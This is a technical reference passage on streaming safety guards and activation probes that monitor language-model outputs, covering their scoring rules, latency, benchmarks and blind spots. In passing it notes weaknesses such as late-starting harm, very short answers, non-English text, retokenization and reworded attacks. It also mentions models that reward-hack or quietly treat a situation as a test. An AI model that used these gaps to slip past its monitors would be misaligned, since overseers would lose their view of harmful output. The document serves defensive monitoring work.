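1. The guard reads the user's prompt. At the special token that ends the user's turn, the prompt head labels the whole prompt, and the surrounding software decides whether the conversation can go on.
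2. The main model starts to answer, and the software passes each new token to the guard. The guard keeps its earlier computation in memory, so it only has to process the new token.
3. The response head labels the answer up to this token as safe, controversial or unsafe. It also predicts a category of harm, such as violence or personal data.
4. If two consecutive tokens get a label other than safe, the guard flags the answer, and the software can stop it.

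If $h$ is the guard's last-layer vector at the current token, the response head computes the probabilities of the three labels as

$$y = \text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{LayerNorm}(W_1 h)).$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices learned in training, LayerNorm rescales the vector, and softmax turns three numbers into probabilities. The prompt head works the same way with its own matrices.

The "Controversial" label covers content that some policies allow and others forbid. A service can treat this content as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting).

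The rule requires two consecutive flags because a guard that gives a verdict on every token has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless tokens, independently of each other, 63% of harmless 200-token answers would contain at least one false flag, but only about 0.5% would contain two in a row. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual benefit is smaller. The rule also can't confirm a flag on a one-token answer such as "Paris" unless the software scores the special token that ends the answer.

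Judging text before it is complete is somewhat less accurate. On seven English benchmarks for classifying responses, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream had an average F1 score of 81.8, compared with 83.7 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, which classifies complete responses. Both averages use the better of the strict and loose settings for each benchmark.

To measure how quickly the guard flagged problems, human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. Reasoning models were harder to monitor. The guard detected the problem within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of the 569 samples that included the model's reasoning.

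### Re-encoding text as it arrives

Qwen3Guard-Stream takes token IDs as input, so according to Qwen's model card, it works best with main models that share Qwen3's tokenizer. For any other model, the developer has to re-encode the text with Qwen3's tokenizer and feed the new tokens to the guard as they arrive.

This is awkward because the last token can change when more text arrives. Suppose the guard uses the toy tokenizer from the start of this reference, and the main model writes "lowest" as "low", "e", "s" and "t".

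| Text so far | Canonical tokens | Token IDs |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | 13 |
| lowe | low + e | 13, 3 |
| lowes | low + es | 13, 10 |
| lowest | low + est | 13, 11 |

After the second piece, the guard has already processed ID 3. When the "s" arrives, ID 3 is no longer part of the canonical sequence. A program that encodes each piece separately and appends the result would give the guard 13, 3, 6, 7. This sequence decodes to the right word, but it is not canonical, and the guard may judge it less reliably.

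The simplest fix is to wait for the end of the word. In most tokenizers, pre-tokenization splits text into words, so a word's tokens are final once the next word begins. The guard then runs one word behind the main model.

If that is too slow, the software can let the guard judge the unfinished word, then remove that word's tokens from the guard's memory and process the word again when more of it arrives. This is easy if the guard stores a separate entry for every token. But in the guard from *HaloGuard 2.0*, 18 of the 24 layers store only a fixed-size running state. The software can't delete individual tokens from that state, so it would have to save a copy of it before each unfinished word.

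### Why training labels depend on the tokenizer

A developer could avoid re-encoding by training a new streaming guard with the main model's tokenizer, but the training labels may not carry over.

The Qwen team had answers labeled only as a whole and needed to find the first unsafe token in each. For every token, several language models continued the answer from that point, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. A larger model then read only the text up to that token and checked whether that text was already unsafe. This second check is necessary because a language model can turn a harmless beginning into a harmful answer. The first token to meet both conditions, and every token after it, received the label of the whole answer.

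A label that marks where unsafe output begins gives a position in one tokenizer's sequence. For example, a tokenizer might split the reply "Good question! It's Paris." into "Good", " question", "!", " It", "'s", " Paris" and ".", so the answer begins at token 6. With a tokenizer that works on bytes, the answer begins at token 21. The label "unsafe from token 6" would be wrong for the second tokenizer, where token 6 is the "q" of "question".

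### StreamGuard: forecasting harm from a text prefix

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, attach each label to a prefix, meaning the text of the answer up to some point. Their guard, StreamGuard, also has a different task. Instead of detecting whether the text is already unsafe, it predicts how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For a prompt $x$ and a prefix $y_{\le t}$, the value to predict is

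$$V^*(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[\mathcal{O}(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y})\big].$$

Here $q$ is a distribution over possible continuations $\tilde{y}$, the sign $\|$ joins two texts, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a safety classifier that scores the complete answer between 0 and 1. Nobody can compute this average over all continuations, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate it from $M = 16$ samples, called rollouts:

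$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big).$$

Suppose 4 of 16 continuations of "The" give away the quiz answer, as do 12 of 16 continuations of "The capital of France is". If the classifier scores each continuation 1 when it gives away the answer and 0 when it doesn't, the targets for the two prefixes are 0.25 and 0.75. Copying the final label to every prefix would instead give "The" a target of 1 whenever the full response gave away the answer.

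Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models each generated four of the rollouts, and Qwen3Guard scored them. In use, StreamGuard flags an answer when its prediction exceeds 0.5 for two consecutive tokens.

The table compares several versions with Qwen3Guard-Stream. F1 is the average over six benchmarks. The timing figures come from the Qwen team's 813 unsafe answers. "On time" means by the end of the sentence that the annotators marked. False alarms were measured on benign answers that resemble unsafe ones.

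| Guard | F1 | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 8B | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 1B | 80.2 | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| StreamGuard, Gemma 3 1B | 81.3 | 92.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| StreamGuard, Qwen3 1.7B | 80.1 | 92.3% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

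At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe answers without raising more false alarms. Its F1 advantage is small and may come partly from the training data, which included the training splits of several of the benchmarks.

The last two rows show whether the labels work for other tokenizers. Kavumba and colleagues created the targets at the Llama 3 tokenizer's token positions. For Gemma and Qwen, they decoded each prefix to text and paired the text with its target. The one-billion-parameter Gemma guard did better than the Llama guard of the same size on most measures, so labels attached to text transfer. The test covered only small models, and a 0.3-billion-parameter Gemma model raised false alarms on 11.6% of the benign answers.

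A guard that labels text needs a prefix that is valid text. For the timing comparison, Kavumba and colleagues decoded each answer after every Qwen token and skipped any prefix that wasn't valid UTF-8 because it ended partway through a character. Skipping these prefixes should do little harm, since a user can't read half a character either, but the guard can check the output less often in languages where many characters are split across tokens.

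The forecasts also depend on which models write the continuations and how the 16 scores are combined. The guard flagged 85.9% of the unsafe answers on time when Qwen2.5-7B wrote all the continuations, compared with 93.8% when Llama 3 8B wrote them. Using the highest score instead of the average raised on-time detection to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8% and lowered average F1 to 79.0.

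### HaloGuard 2.0: marking the first harmful character

Another solution is to record the position of the character at which an answer becomes unsafe. In the quiz reply, this is the "P" of "Paris", which is the 21st character under any tokenizer. The training software for *HaloGuard 2.0* finds the first token that ends after the start of the harmful passage, then labels it and all later tokens unsafe. A token such as " Paris" is therefore labelled unsafe even though it begins with a harmless space.

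For about half of the unsafe answers in the second phase of training, a language model wrote a safe opening and a harmful continuation as separate texts, so the exact boundary between them is known. Training weights tokens within 16 positions of that boundary three to five times as heavily as others, because the guard learns from them when to react.

The guard gives each token a probability $p_t$ that the answer so far is unsafe. It flags the answer at the first token for which

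$$p_t \ge 0.975 \quad \text{or} \quad \min(p_{t-1}, p_t) \ge 0.70.$$

Scores of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.40 would not stop an answer, but 0.75 followed by 0.72 would, and so would a single 0.98. The single-score condition lets the guard flag a one-token answer, which the rule of two consecutive flags can't do.

#### Does the guard read the answer?

A streaming guard can score well on many datasets by judging the prompt alone. In the first training corpus for one such guard, 97.8% of the unsafe answers were unsafe from their first token, so the corpus provided little training in detecting where harm begins.

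After the first phase of training, the guard was evidently reacting to the prompt. It was tested on 332 prompts, each with a safe answer and an answer that becomes unsafe partway through. It correctly flagged only the unsafe answer for 13.9% of the prompts, flagged both answers for 45.8% and flagged neither for 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which a guard that read the answers and sometimes misjudged them would occasionally do. On the unsafe answers, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

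The developers then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers, with safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. Both answers in a pair had to come from the same language model. In an earlier attempt, the two answers came from different models, and the share of pairs the guard judged correctly rose to 88%, while average F1 on ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned partly to recognize the two models' writing styles.

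The released guard averages the weights of the original and the retrained copy. Its average F1 on six English benchmarks is 83.6, up from 72.8 before the correction, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. The best Qwen3Guard-Stream model averages 81.0 on the same benchmarks and has five times as many parameters.

This comparison favours the new guard, because its developers collected its errors on those same six benchmarks and designed the corrective data to fix them. They kept copies of the benchmark answers out of the training data, but still trained the guard to correct the kinds of mistakes it had made on the benchmarks. On WildGuardTest, one of the six, it misses 30.1% of the unsafe answers, slightly more than before the correction.

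In an earlier round of development, averaging the weights raised F1 on the benchmarks from 76.3 for the retrained copy alone to 81.0, but lowered recall for harm that starts partway through an answer from 72.6% to 47.6%. An operator who mainly wants to stop harmful answers early might prefer a mix closer to the retrained copy.

### The Streaming Content Monitor: counting harmful words

Li and colleagues label individual words. In their dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers, a language model marks the harmful sentences. A program then labels the nouns, verbs and other content words in these sentences harmful, but not function words such as prepositions. Each token takes the label of the word it belongs to, so the labels work with any tokenizer. But the labels are crude. If "The capital is Paris" were marked harmful, "capital" would get the same label as "Paris", although it doesn't reveal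 the answer.

Their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from these labels and from labels for whole answers. During training, a second classifier judges the complete answer, and the training objective rewards agreement between the two. Let $c_{\text{hol}}$ be the predicted probability that the complete answer is harmful and $c_{\text{tok}}$ the highest score of any single token. One part of the objective maximizes

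$$1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \cdot c_{\text{tok}}.$$

If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is 0.9, the value is 0.28 when $c_{\text{tok}}$ is 0.2 and 0.955 when $c_{\text{tok}}$ is 0.95. The guard therefore learns that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. After training, the developers remove the second classifier.

The monitor stops an answer once it has counted $k$ harmful tokens, consecutive or not. A service can choose $k$ to suit its users. When Li and colleagues increased $k$, precision (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful answers caught) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

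The seven-billion-parameter monitor reached an F1 of 97.5, averaged over harmful and benign answers. An ordinary classifier of the same size scored 92.8 on complete answers and 78.6 on answers still being generated. On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. These results come from a held-out part of the same dataset, with labels produced the same way, so they are not comparable with the scores of the other guards.

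A running count also depends on the tokenizer and on the length of the answer. A harmful word made of three tokens can count three times, so the same $k$ is stricter in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, a harmless answer of 5,000 tokens would get about five flags. Developers should therefore choose $k$ separately for each language and test it on long answers.

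### Checking tokens or sentences

A guard can also wait for the end of each sentence, which gives it more context and reduces the number of checks. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds new text in a buffer that the user can't see. When a sentence is complete, SentGuard checks the answer up to that point while the main model writes the next sentence, and the user sees the completed sentence only after it has passed.

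SentGuard takes text as input, so the software can re-encode the whole answer for each check, and it doesn't matter if the last token changes between checks.

#### How much time the checks add

Yu and colleagues give formulas for three ways of checking an answer. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the answer, $M$ the number of sentences, $D$ the time for one check and $v$ the main model's speed in tokens per second. Generating the answer takes $N/v$ seconds. The total times are

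$$T_{\text{end}} = \frac{N}{v} + D, \qquad T_{\text{block}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD, \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\Delta + D,$$

$$\text{with} \quad \Delta = \max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right).$$

$T_{\text{end}}$ applies when a single check runs after the whole answer is written. $T_{\text{block}}$ applies when the main model pauses during every check, and $T_{\text{parallel}}$ applies when it keeps writing. $\Delta$ is the extra wait if a check takes longer than writing the next sentence.

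The average answer in the test had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, generating that answer takes 3.2 seconds, or 0.2 seconds per sentence. Each check finishes well before the next sentence is complete, so $\Delta$ is zero.

| Method | Total time | First checked text appears after |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Check each sentence, main model pauses | 3.78 s | 0.24 s |
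| Check each sentence in parallel | 3.24 s | 0.24 s |

Parallel checking takes no longer overall than a single check at the end, and the user can start reading three seconds earlier. The advantage shrinks only when the main model writes more than about 278 tokens a second, because a sentence then takes less time to write than to check. These figures are estimates from replayed answers with sentences of equal length, not measurements of a live service.

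The same formulas show why token-level guards need a different design. SentGuard is a language model that generates its verdict as text. If it checked every token, $M$ would be 160 and $\Delta$ would be 16 milliseconds, and the answer would take 5.78 seconds even with parallel checking. A guard that only computes a score is much faster. The largest StreamGuard takes 9.5 milliseconds per token on an H100, a data-centre chip, so the answer would take 3.21 seconds.

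For services that show tokens without waiting for the verdict, Kavumba and colleagues compare the guard's time per token, $r$, with the main model's, $g$. After the guard has reached a decision to block, about

$$\max\left(0,\; \lceil r/g \rceil - 1\right)$$

more tokens reach the user. They measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for Llama 3 8B, so the ratio for the largest StreamGuard is 0.97 and no further token gets through on average. That leaves almost no margin if a check takes longer than usual. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needs 99.2 milliseconds per token, the ratio is below 0.1.

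The average time per token can be misleading when a guard checks many answers at once. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 0.37 milliseconds per token when one H100 checks 64 answers at the same time. This is the 23.7 milliseconds the guard takes to process one token from each answer, divided by 64. It is the right figure for estimating how many chips a service needs, but each verdict still takes 23.7 milliseconds. A main model that writes 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds, so the guard would slowly fall behind unless it sometimes processed two waiting tokens in one step. The guard's developers expect further optimization to make the steps faster, at least for single answers.

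#### How accurate sentence-level checks are

Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on the four benchmarks that other groups created.

| Benchmark | SentGuard, detected | Qwen3Guard-Stream, detected | SentGuard, false alarms | Qwen3Guard-Stream, false alarms |
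|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

SentGuard detects more unsafe answers early, with about the same rate of false alarms. Most of its lead comes from WildGuardTest. The gap is even wider on the fifth benchmark (89.8% against 36.9%), but Yu and colleagues built that benchmark using the same process as for SentGuard's training data.

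Much of this result came from training on unfinished answers. The full method detected 88.7% of the unsafe answers in WildGuardTest within two sentences, while a version trained only on complete answers detected 61.3%. The better results may therefore come as much from the training data as from checking whole sentences instead of tokens.

The software ends a "sentence" at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, including the Chinese versions, so the average "sentence" is only ten tokens long. It has no rule for decimal numbers and would split "3.14" after the point. Its list of marks lacks the vertical bar that ends a Hindi sentence, and Thai normally uses no full stop, so a long passage in either language could collect in the buffer before the first check. A developer can prevent this by adding the missing marks and a maximum length.

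### What the benchmarks leave out

Most tests of timing include few answers in which the harm starts late. In 91% of the Qwen team's 813 timing examples, the first sentence is the unsafe one. All the examples are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every answer at its second token would get a perfect score. The false-alarm tests would expose that guard, but they might miss one that judges only the prompt, because some datasets contain few safe answers to harmful prompts. SentGuard's measure has a similar weakness, because it counts a flag within the first two sentences as a success even if the harm begins in the tenth. Matched pairs directly test whether a guard responds to harm in the answer when it appears, and developers could create them for any policy.

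Very short harmful answers are also rare in the benchmarks, so a rule that needs several flagged tokens loses almost nothing in average F1 by missing them. The multilingual version of the HaloGuard model requires three consecutive high scores, so it can never flag an answer of one or two tokens, such as a "yes" that is harmful because of the question it answers. How many words a rule misses depends on the tokenizer, since three tokens may be three words in English but a single word in a language whose words the tokenizer splits into several tokens. A developer can check for this gap by listing the shortest harmful answers the policy covers and counting their tokens in each language.

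F1 also doesn't measure how much the user has read before the flag. A guard that flags an answer at its last token scores the same as one that flags it at the first harmful word. Even a good token-level guard lets through the tokens between the start of the harm and the flag, unless the service holds back some text. *HaloGuard 2.0* recommends a short buffer for the most severe kinds of harm. At 50 tokens a second, holding back ten tokens delays the answer by 0.2 seconds. A text filter needs a similar buffer to match words that are split across chunks.

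Evidence on when checks detect unsafe output is weakest outside English. The multilingual HaloGuard model is trained on data with one label per answer, so an unsafe answer counts as unsafe from its first token. The model misses 22.2% of unsafe answers in Hindi and 4.6% in English. The reported results don't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data.

None of these benchmarks tests a guard on text that arrives in another tokenizer's pieces and has to be re-encoded. A developer who combines a streaming guard with a main model from a different family can test this by sending the guard the same answers in pieces of different sizes, including some that end partway through a word or character. If the verdict or stopping point changes with piece size, the re-encoding needs to be fixed before the guard is deployed.

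## Monitors that read the model's internal activations

An activation probe doesn't need to re-encode text because it reads the vectors that the main model computes while processing its own tokens. These are the exact tokens in the model's context, including special tokens and any non-canonical splits. An external streaming guard with a different tokenizer may have to revise its tokens for an unfinished word as more text arrives. The probe never has to, because each new token adds one vector and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

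### How a probe computes a score

The simplest probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat as the baseline. A developer runs the main model on texts labelled harmful or harmless and stores the vectors. If $x_t$ is the vector at token $t$, the probe computes

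$$z_t = w \cdot x_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}.$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The score $z_t$ is called a logit, and $p_t$ is the estimated probability of harm. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but in a two-number example with $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and $x_t = (1.5, 0.5)$, the logit is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

A probe needs very little extra computation, because the main model has already computed the activations it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. It needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

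Running a probe requires changes to the serving software. Programs such as vLLM process tokens from many users' requests in a single pass through the network. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running probes in such programs, with a component that traces each row of activations back to its request and token position. An error in this tracing would attach a score to the wrong text. The developer also has to decide whether the model should continue its answer if the probe crashes or takes too long.

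Probes can also detect things that a model's text doesn't reveal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing what was intended. The probes caught cases that other language models had missed when reading the model's written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

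### Combining scores over tokens

A probe scores every token, but a service needs one verdict. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three common rules for turning the scores into a verdict. The first uses only the last token, the second averages the scores of all tokens, and the third, attention pooling, learns how much weight to give each token.

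Other rules look for a peak. The software can take the highest single score, the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens, or the peak of an exponential moving average,

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1 - \alpha)\, e_{t-1}.$$

In this invented example, harmless tokens each score −2, the 10 tokens of a harmful passage each score 3, and the service flags anything that scores above 0. The last column shows a harmless text in which one token scores 5 by mistake.

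| Rule | Harmful passage in 20 tokens | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | One wrong score in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.5 | −1.95 | −1.99 |
| Highest single score | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Peak of moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest 10-token average | 3 | 3 | −1.3 |

The overall average misses the passage in a long text. The highest single score and the moving average detect it but also raise a false alarm. Only the 10-token average classifies all three texts correctly.

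Tests on a commercial model show the same pattern. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless code.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
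| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, peak of moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention pooling over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention pooling within 10 tokens, highest value | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The probe that used the 10-token rule still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that an automated process had reworded.

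Kramár and colleagues then passed the 8% of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system also puts a probe before a larger classifier, but it checks answers as well as prompts. It is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier classifiers that judged prompts and answers separately could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together.

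The probe joins the activations of all layers into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turned $z_t$ into $p_t$ above. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, using fewer layers consistently gave worse results.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, meaning a prompt and its answer, and don't mark where the harm begins. If the probe simply learned the final label at every token, it would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. First, they replaced each logit with the average of the latest 16, $\bar{z}_t$, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. Second, they weighted the training loss at each position by

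$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 1.$$

Suppose a harmful exchange had only two positions, a harmless opening with an average of −4 and a harmful passage with an average of 2. The opening would get 0.25% of the weight and the passage 99.75%, so training would barely penalize the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, any confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training corrects it strongly. Both changes improved the results, and combining them worked best.

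In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average, because the software then has to store only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around the safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The probe's scores correlated less with the guard's than two guards' scores did with each other, and averaging the probe's score with the guard's worked better than using either alone.

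The production system uses both:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the main model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and the answer together.
3. The software combines the two logits as $0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$ and refuses if the result is too high.

A first-stage alarm only leads to another check, so the probe's threshold can be low. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh the probe.

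From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the verdicts don't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. In the table, which compares the system with its predecessors, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

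| System | Compute (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Newer models and faster software account for part of that reduction, so the eightfold reduction from the earlier two-stage system better measures the probe's contribution. The refusal rate is well below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first published version, but slightly above the rates of the two intermediate systems.

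Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that worked on all eight questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but not that it is harder to defeat than the two-stage system without a probe. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be chance.

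### NExT-Guard: features from an existing guard

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn a guard that classifies complete texts into a streaming guard without labelling individual tokens. They reason that a guard must detect signs of risk as it processes a text, even if it outputs its classification only at the end.

To find these signs, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They run the guard on texts labelled safe or unsafe as a whole and record each feature's highest value in each text. Feature $j$ then gets the score

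$$s_j = \frac{\bar{u}_j - \bar{r}_j}{\mathrm{SD}(u_j) + \mathrm{SD}(r_j)},$$

where $u_j$ stands for those values in the unsafe texts and $r_j$ for those in the safe texts, a bar marks the mean, and SD is the standard deviation. A feature that averages 2.0 in unsafe texts and 0.4 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, scores 2. The method typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. While an answer streams, it computes the risk at token $t$ as

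$$c_t = \sum_{j} s_j\, v_j(t),$$

with $v_j(t)$ as the feature's current value, and stops the answer when $c_t$ passes a threshold.

Fang and colleagues applied this to Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. The table compares F1 scores with those of the original guard, which reads the complete text.

| Benchmark | NExT-Guard | Original guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts: Aegis | 88.9 | 75.0 |
| Prompts: Aegis 2.0 | 84.0 | 81.3 |
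| Prompts: SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| Responses: SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.2 |
| Responses: BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.8 |
| Responses: Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 85.1 |

The streaming version averages 84.3 on responses, against 77.7 for the original guard, but the whole gain comes from SafeRLHF. On the other two response benchmarks, it scores two to four points lower, which is a more plausible effect of judging unfinished text.

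Annotators also marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. NExT-Guard's stopping points had a similar distribution to these marks, while Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop earlier. The distributions could be similar even if NExT-Guard stopped at the wrong place in some responses.

The labels apply to whole texts, so a developer can reuse them with any tokenizer. But NExT-Guard reads the guard's activations, not the main model's, so the text must still go through the guard's tokenizer. If the main model uses a different tokenizer, the problem of re-encoding unfinished words returns.

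Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons as detectors, which required neither labels nor an autoencoder. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

### What still depends on the tokenizer

Probes read the main model's activations, so they don't need to tokenize the text again. But they compute one score per token, so every window and threshold still depends on how the main model's tokenizer divides the text.

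A 16-token window covers about 72 characters at 4.5 characters per token and 40 characters at 2.5. In a language with short tokens, the probe therefore averages over less text, and a burst of high scores on one phrase is more likely to fill the window. Peak rules are also more likely to raise false alarms, because the same length of text contains more tokens. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless 2,000-character text would trigger at least one 4.3% of the time at 4.5 characters per token and 7.7% of the time at 2.5.

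Developers can define the window in characters and average the scores of all tokens within it. Each window then covers the same length of text in every language, but the number of scores in it varies by language, so developers still need to test the threshold in each one.

The vectors also differ between languages. A probe trained on English measures activations along a direction learned from English text. If harmful content shifts the activations by a vector of length $\|\delta\|$ at an angle $\theta$ to that direction, the probe measures $\|\delta\|\cos\theta$. If the shift in another language is 20% shorter and the cosine is 0.7, the probe measures 56% of what it would for a full-length shift along the English direction.

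*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured both quantities for a direction associated with a model's role as an assistant. Languages that the tokenizer split more finely had shorter vectors (a correlation of −0.755) that were less similar to the English vector (−0.875). After the analysis accounted for each language's share of web text, the link with length disappeared, but a smaller link with similarity remained. Tokenization may explain part of the difference, though the study did not test a harm probe.

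In some languages, a probe may not work at all. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes to detect grammatical errors in 17 languages. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probes did no better than guessing, even when trained and tested on the same language. Safety probes have a different task, but this result is a reason to test them separately in each language.

Unfamiliar tokenizations can weaken the signal too, as they did for Wolf and colleagues' refusal probe. The probe worked from the same tokens as the model, but the retokenization had changed the activations it read. A guard that re-encodes the text would not be affected, but in a two-stage system the guard runs only if the probe escalates. Developers can train the probe on varied tokenizations, or accept only text and encode it themselves.

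A probe's accuracy can also depend on which token it reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested probes that read the last token after the chat template to detect whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from real use. The probes worked in the middle to late layers of five models, but in a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe was near chance in all but the first few layers. Editing the chat template can change which token comes last, so a developer who does this should retest any probe that reads that position.

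Each probe is also specific to one model, because another model's vectors may have a different number of dimensions and the same direction will generally represent something else. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 for their experiments and from Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. A developer can reuse labelled conversations for a new model, but must compute new activations, retrain the probe and set a new threshold.

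Small numerical differences between runs matter much less. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size or numerical precision altered fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on prompts. During generation, these differences sometimes led the model to choose another token, and almost all verdict changes occurred in those cases. Most of the changes were not visible in overall accuracy, so developers should compare verdicts example by example.

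### Use in production

Several companies now use probes in their safeguards. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

Anthropic also uses tools that translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Unlike a probe, the method needs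 no list of harms in advance. However, the descriptions can contain invented details, and each one takes hundreds of tokens to write, as *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of May and June* points out. Describing every token of a long answer would therefore take far too much compute, so a monitor has to select which positions to read.

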